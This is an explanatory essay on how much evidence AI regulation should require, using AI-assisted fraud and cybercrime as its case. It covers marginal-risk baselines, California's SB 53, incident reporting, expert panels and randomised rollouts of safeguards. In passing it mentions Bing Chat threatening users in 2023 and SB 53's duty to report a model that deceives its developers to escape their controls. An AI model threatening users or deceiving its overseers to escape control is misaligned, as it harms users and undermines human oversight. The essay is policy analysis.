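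### The case for demanding evidence first

In a 2024 statement on Stanford RegLab's website, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of those risks could do more harm than good. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that September when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recounts that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and wanted governments to keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks relative to other computer systems.

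The best argument for this position is that a rule has drawbacks whether or not the harm it targets is real. Raw crash reports made Waymo's driverless cars look much more dangerous than human drivers. If an official had banned the cars on that evidence, the public could have suffered up to 841 more injury crashes, based on Waymo's figures for crashes its cars have avoided. Feared harms may also turn out smaller than expected. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them.

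Evidence of marginal risk also helps governments choose the right rule. If criminals could steal just as much without AI, restricting AI models would inconvenience millions of legitimate users and prevent no thefts. Better payment checks would reduce theft whether or not criminals used AI.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, which excludes many of AI's effects on society.

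A good safety record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Even if each flight had a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about one time in 20.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They add that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI or data companies. A note added later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

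Low statistical power supports Casper and colleagues' argument better than conflicts of interest do. If AI had raised fraud losses by 20 percent in 2023, a forecast from the FBI's totals would have had only a 17 percent chance of producing a significant result. A government that waited for a significant result before acting would have failed to act about five times out of six, and the null result would have been almost no evidence about whether AI had raised losses.

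Supporters of a high standard of evidence reasonably reply that the same poor data would make a useless rule hard to identify. If regulators can't detect a 20 percent rise in fraud, they also can't tell whether a new law has reversed it, so a bad law could stay in force for decades.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues try to get around this disagreement by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation sets procedures developers must follow, such as registering models, assessing risks or reporting incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully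 adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Many people on the other side agree with much of this. Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) around the time of his veto, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. The report recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but it does not insist on observed harm. It argues that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. It accepts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and it favours rules that generate more evidence. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about substantive rules.

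Process rules take money and work, however. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, since at worst it creates unnecessary paperwork. But Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a mandatory system for reporting cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. They also warn that if the criteria are too broad, unimportant reports can bury the important ones.

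Some companies fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information those rules produced persuaded policymakers, and that this is how a democracy should work. Their answer is convincing if the information is sound, but people can draw false conclusions from raw counts, as they could have from Waymo's crash reports.

### What each mistake costs

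The strength of evidence a regulator needs depends on what it would cost to be wrong. Suppose AI is either adding $10 billion a year to a country's fraud losses or adding nothing. A light rule, such as making banks warn customers about unusual payments, costs $0.1 billion a year and would prevent 30 percent of the added losses. A strict rule, such as withdrawing a popular type of AI model, costs $4 billion and would prevent 80 percent. The table adds the cost of each rule to the losses that remain, in billions of dollars a year:

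| Decision | If AI adds $10 billion | If AI adds nothing | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Light rule | 7.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Strict rule | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The light rule is better than waiting if there is more than about a 3 percent chance that AI is adding the losses (0.1/3). The strict rule becomes the best choice only above 78 percent. Between those two figures, the regulator should adopt the light rule and keep looking for evidence. (Warnings would also prevent some fraud that has nothing to do with AI, so the table understates their value.)

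New evidence changes which rule is best only if it moves the probability past one of those figures. If the probability starts at 50 percent, the light rule is still best after a null result, even from a study with 80 percent power. A significant result from such a study justifies the strict rule, but one from a study with 10 percent power does not.

Waiting makes most sense when a rule would be hard to repeal and a good study is expected. Suppose the strict rule has to stay in force for ten years. If AI is as likely to be harmful as not, adopting the rule now costs $50 billion on average over the decade. Waiting one year for a study that settles the question, and adopting the rule only if AI is harmful, costs $32 billion. Using the light rule during that year lowers the cost to about $31 billion. But if no study can settle the question, waiting for the whole decade also costs $50 billion,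 and keeping the light rule costs $36 billion. A regulator who decides to wait should therefore be able to name the study that will settle the question and the date its results are due.

The calculation is much less helpful for catastrophes. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, the strict rule would be better than waiting even if the probability were only 0.5 percent a year, and no data can distinguish 0.5 percent from 0.05 percent for something that has never happened. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate it. People who accept that view will reject the calculation. Others will reply that refusing to estimate the probability does not make it zero, and more fraud statistics would not resolve the disagreement.

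### When every new model looks harmless

A developer or regulator can also use marginal risk as a standard for individual models, asking how much harm a new model would add and allowing its release if the answer is small enough. The result depends heavily on the baseline.

Small increases can add up, as in the earlier example of five models that each raised cybercrime damage by 4 percent, and a developer could exploit this. Suppose a regulator allows any model that would raise damage by less than 5 percent over the level with existing models. A model that would raise it by 21 percent would fail, but the developer could cause the same total increase by releasing four models in turn that each raise damage by 4.9 percent and pass the test (1.049⁴ = 1.21). With several competing developers, damage would grow faster. If five of them each released one such model a year, damage would double in about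 three years without any model failing the test.

When models are interchangeable, removing one may not reduce damage, even if AI increases damage overall. Suppose damage is $500 billion a year without AI and $600 billion if criminals have model A, model B or both. If they have both, removing only one leaves damage at $600 billion.

| Models available | Yearly damage | Change if A is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
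| Neither | $500 billion | |
| A only | $600 billion | −$100 billion |
| B only | $600 billion | |
| A and B | $600 billion | 0 |

When both models are available, each developer can truthfully report that its model adds nothing, because criminals would use the other one instead. Yet together the two models add $100 billion. Zero is the right estimate for a regulator who can restrict only one of the models, but it is badly misleading for a government that could restrict both.

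There is also a moral objection to excusing a company because its marginal risk is small. A factory that dumps poison into a river cannot excuse itself by showing that another factory has already made the water deadly. Most people think everyone has a duty not to endanger others, even when somebody else is doing the same. If every company calculates its marginal risk by taking its rivals' behaviour as given, none has a reason to stop, although all might prefer an agreement to stop together. A developer could reply that it makes the world safer by drawing customers away from a more careless rival. That may be true, but the developer should have to show that customers are switching and that its own model does less harm.

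*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers specify which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A fixed pre-AI baseline would show the accumulated increase in risk, but it gets harder to estimate every year. Experimenters can easily compare a new model with last year's, but by 2030 they will struggle to find participants who work as people did in 2021, and estimating how much fraud there would have been without chatbots will be even harder. Developers could reasonably report both figures, using the comparison with existing models to decide whether to release a particular model and the pre-AI comparison to track the total.

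California has written part of a pre-AI baseline into law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in a database of AI legislation, shows that developers may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are the general-purpose models behind chatbots. A developer can cite a textbook with the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The exemption covers only information, so it does not apply to an AI agent that carries out an attack itself.

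### A billion dollars from a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from "a single incident", so separate losses over a year can't be added together to reach the threshold. Lukosiute and colleagues calculated that a 0.2 percent rise in cybercrime would add $1 billion a year, but such a rise would normally consist of many thousands of small losses and would not meet the definition.

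The definition excludes most AI-assisted fraud for another reason. Thefts and cyberattacks count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A gang that uses a chatbot to write its emails is supervising the chatbot. A harder case would be an unsupervised AI agent that stole $100,000 from each of 10,000 people. The total would be $1 billion, but the act does not define "single incident", so a court might have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 10,000.

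Investigators would easily notice a single loss of $1 billion. The baseline for such losses is close to zero, and experts can spend months on each one. Investigators would still have to establish whether the model "materially contributed", which is not the same as a marginal contribution. If attackers used AI to write a program in an hour that would otherwise have taken them a week, a court might well find that the AI contributed materially, even though the attack would have happened without it.

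Yearly totals have the opposite problem. They include the small losses, but nobody can measure the totals precisely. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars. If worldwide damage varied as much from year to year as the losses reported to the FBI, AI would have to add about $340 billion to a $500 billion total before regulators could reliably detect the increase using a forecast from three years of growth. The British business survey is much more precise. If damage rose in proportion to the share of firms attacked, regulators could use that survey to detect an increase equivalent to about $60 billion worldwide, but not to show that AI caused it. A rule that took effect only once AI had been shown to add $10 billion a year would probably never take effect.

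Some companies and governments set no explicit amount. Lukosiute and colleagues note that Anthropic's first safety policy mentioned a sum similar to OpenAI's, but the 2025 version gave none. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could cover a large increase in small attacks as well as one enormous attack. The code would then cover far more cybercrime than SB 53 does, but developers would have to decide how large an increase matters.

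### Why incident reports supply no baseline

Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. Developers must also report when, outside a test, a model deceives them to escape their controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can submit reports too. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires both incident reports and monitoring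 of models after release, according to Casper and colleagues.

These reporting duties will reveal events that companies might otherwise have kept quiet, and a single well-documented case can alert regulators to a danger nobody had thought of. But California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, so outside researchers will see only the anonymised summary that the state must publish each year from 2027, and that summary will include few ordinary scams.

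Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often they occur per use of AI. If incidents doubled from 2027 to 2028 while use of the models tripled, the rate per use would have fallen by a third, but nobody could tell without usage figures. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored 15 percent on average for disclosing how people use their models and with what effects, the lowest score for any area. Knowing the rate would still not show how many similar incidents would have happened without AI.

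Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. In the United States, doctors and patients can report illnesses that follow a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused them. Suppose a million people receive a new vaccine, and a certain illness normally affects 12 in every 100,000 people a year. About ten of the million would fall ill within 30 days by coincidence. Ten reports would be no cause for alarm if doctors reported every case. If they reported only half, ten reports would mean 20 cases, twice the expected number, and the regulator should investigate.

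Using reports of illness after vaccination to judge whether a vaccine causes harm requires knowing how many people were vaccinated, how common the illness normally is and roughly how many cases go unreported. The equivalent figures for AI fraud are usually missing. Nobody outside the gangs that send them knows how many people receive AI-written scam messages, and the normal rate of fraud varies far more from year to year than the rates of most illnesses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend incident reporting for AI, but say it complements randomised trials and large studies and cannot replace them. They also mention evidence that many people fail to report reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. For AI, they suggest starting with a narrow set of clearly defined harms and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

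### A panel that watches typical attacks

Because total damage is too noisy, Lukosiute and colleagues propose tracking a representative set of attack chains, the sequences of steps criminals follow to commit common crimes. Researchers would weight each chain by its share of total damage and choose signals of AI's effect on it, such as changes in the methods that security companies observe or in the workforce of fraud operations. A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would regularly review the signals and estimate whether AI's effect had passed a level that matters for policy, such as a 20 percent increase in the damage from one type of crime.

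Suppose investment scams cause half of the damage, business email fraud 30 percent and ransomware 20 percent. The panel judges that AI has raised the first by 30 percent and the second by 10 percent, and lowered the third by 5 percent. The overall increase is

0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 17 percent

A regulator with a 20 percent threshold for all cybercrime would not act yet, but one that applied the same threshold to each type of crime would act on investment scams.

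Signals of AI's contribution can be hard to interpret. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates that criminals may be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to work on online scams. Gangs might want fewer captives if AI did the work more cheaply, but more if it made each captive more productive. A shrinking workforce could therefore mean that AI had taken over the work, in which case fraud would probably rise, or that police had closed some compounds, in which case it would probably fall.

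The panel's estimates would still be opinions, and members who read the same reports could all make the same mistake. One remedy is to ask them for predictions that can be checked later, such as the share of firms that report a breach in the next British survey. A panel that often missed badly on these predictions would deserve less trust on questions that can't be checked.

### Better surveys, forms and access

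Regular surveys of victims would give the panel firmer evidence. Lukosiute and colleagues want more frequent surveys that ask the same questions in many countries, since their estimate of worldwide damage relies on British and American data. To detect a 20% rise in bank and card fraud from one American survey to the next, each survey would need about 40,000 adults, four times as many as the existing one. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 150,000. Such surveys could show whether fraud had risen, but not why.

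Crime report forms could help with the second question at little cost. The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. It could instead ask every complainant whether AI seemed to be involved, what the criminal apparently used it for, and how the complainant knew. The FBI could then separate complaints in which an expert had identified a cloned voice from those based only on suspicion. It should keep the old label alongside the new questions for at least a year so that people don't mistake a change in the form for a change in crime.

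Companies hold much of the missing data on denominators. Email providers know how many messages they block and deliver, social networks know how many fake accounts they remove, and banks know which payments customers later dispute. Weekly totals by country and type of scam would be enough for many comparisons researchers want to make, and would not reveal anybody's messages. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host AI models publish regular reports on their use, which would help researchers score how exposed different places and industries are. They also support legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because many developers can ban these testers under their terms of service. Such protection would produce better evidence on what models can do, but researchers would still need the companies' records to learn how much harm criminals do with them.

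### Introducing safeguards in random order

A regulator can also produce good evidence by phasing in a rule in random order, as a bank could with payment screening. For example, a regulator that wants banks to hold a customer's first payment to a new recipient for a day could randomly choose half of the banks to start in January and have the rest start in July.

If each half has a million customers and would have 1,000 frauds in those six months without the delay, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 45 frauds (√2,000). The regulator could reliably detect a reduction of about 125 frauds, or 12.5 percent. If a typical campaign hits ten customers, the regulator could reliably detect only reductions of about 40 percent or more. Differences between banks would add more noise, which the regulator could reduce by comparing each bank with its own past.

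Criminals may respond to the delay by moving to banks that have not introduced it yet. To measure this spillover, the regulator could randomly assign each region to have the delay at all of its banks, half of them or none. If customers of banks without the delay suffer more fraud in the half-covered regions than in the uncovered ones, criminals have probably moved.

Randomised trials work less well for safeguards inside an AI model. A developer could give a stricter fraud filter to a random half of its users, but the victims are other people, and nobody can link most frauds to the account that wrote the message. It is better to run the trials at banks, telephone companies and email providers, where the losses occur.

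A random order leaves half of the public without the safeguard for six months. This delay is easier to justify when nobody knows yet whether the safeguard works, or when the banks could not all start at once anyway. If fraud falls sharply at the first group of banks, the regulator can let the second group start earlier.

An experiment of this kind estimates how much fraud the delay prevents, not how much fraud AI adds. Regulators can make many decisions without knowing how much AI adds. If holding payments for a day prevents a fifth of frauds at a reasonable cost, the delay is worth keeping whether a person or a chatbot wrote the scam messages.
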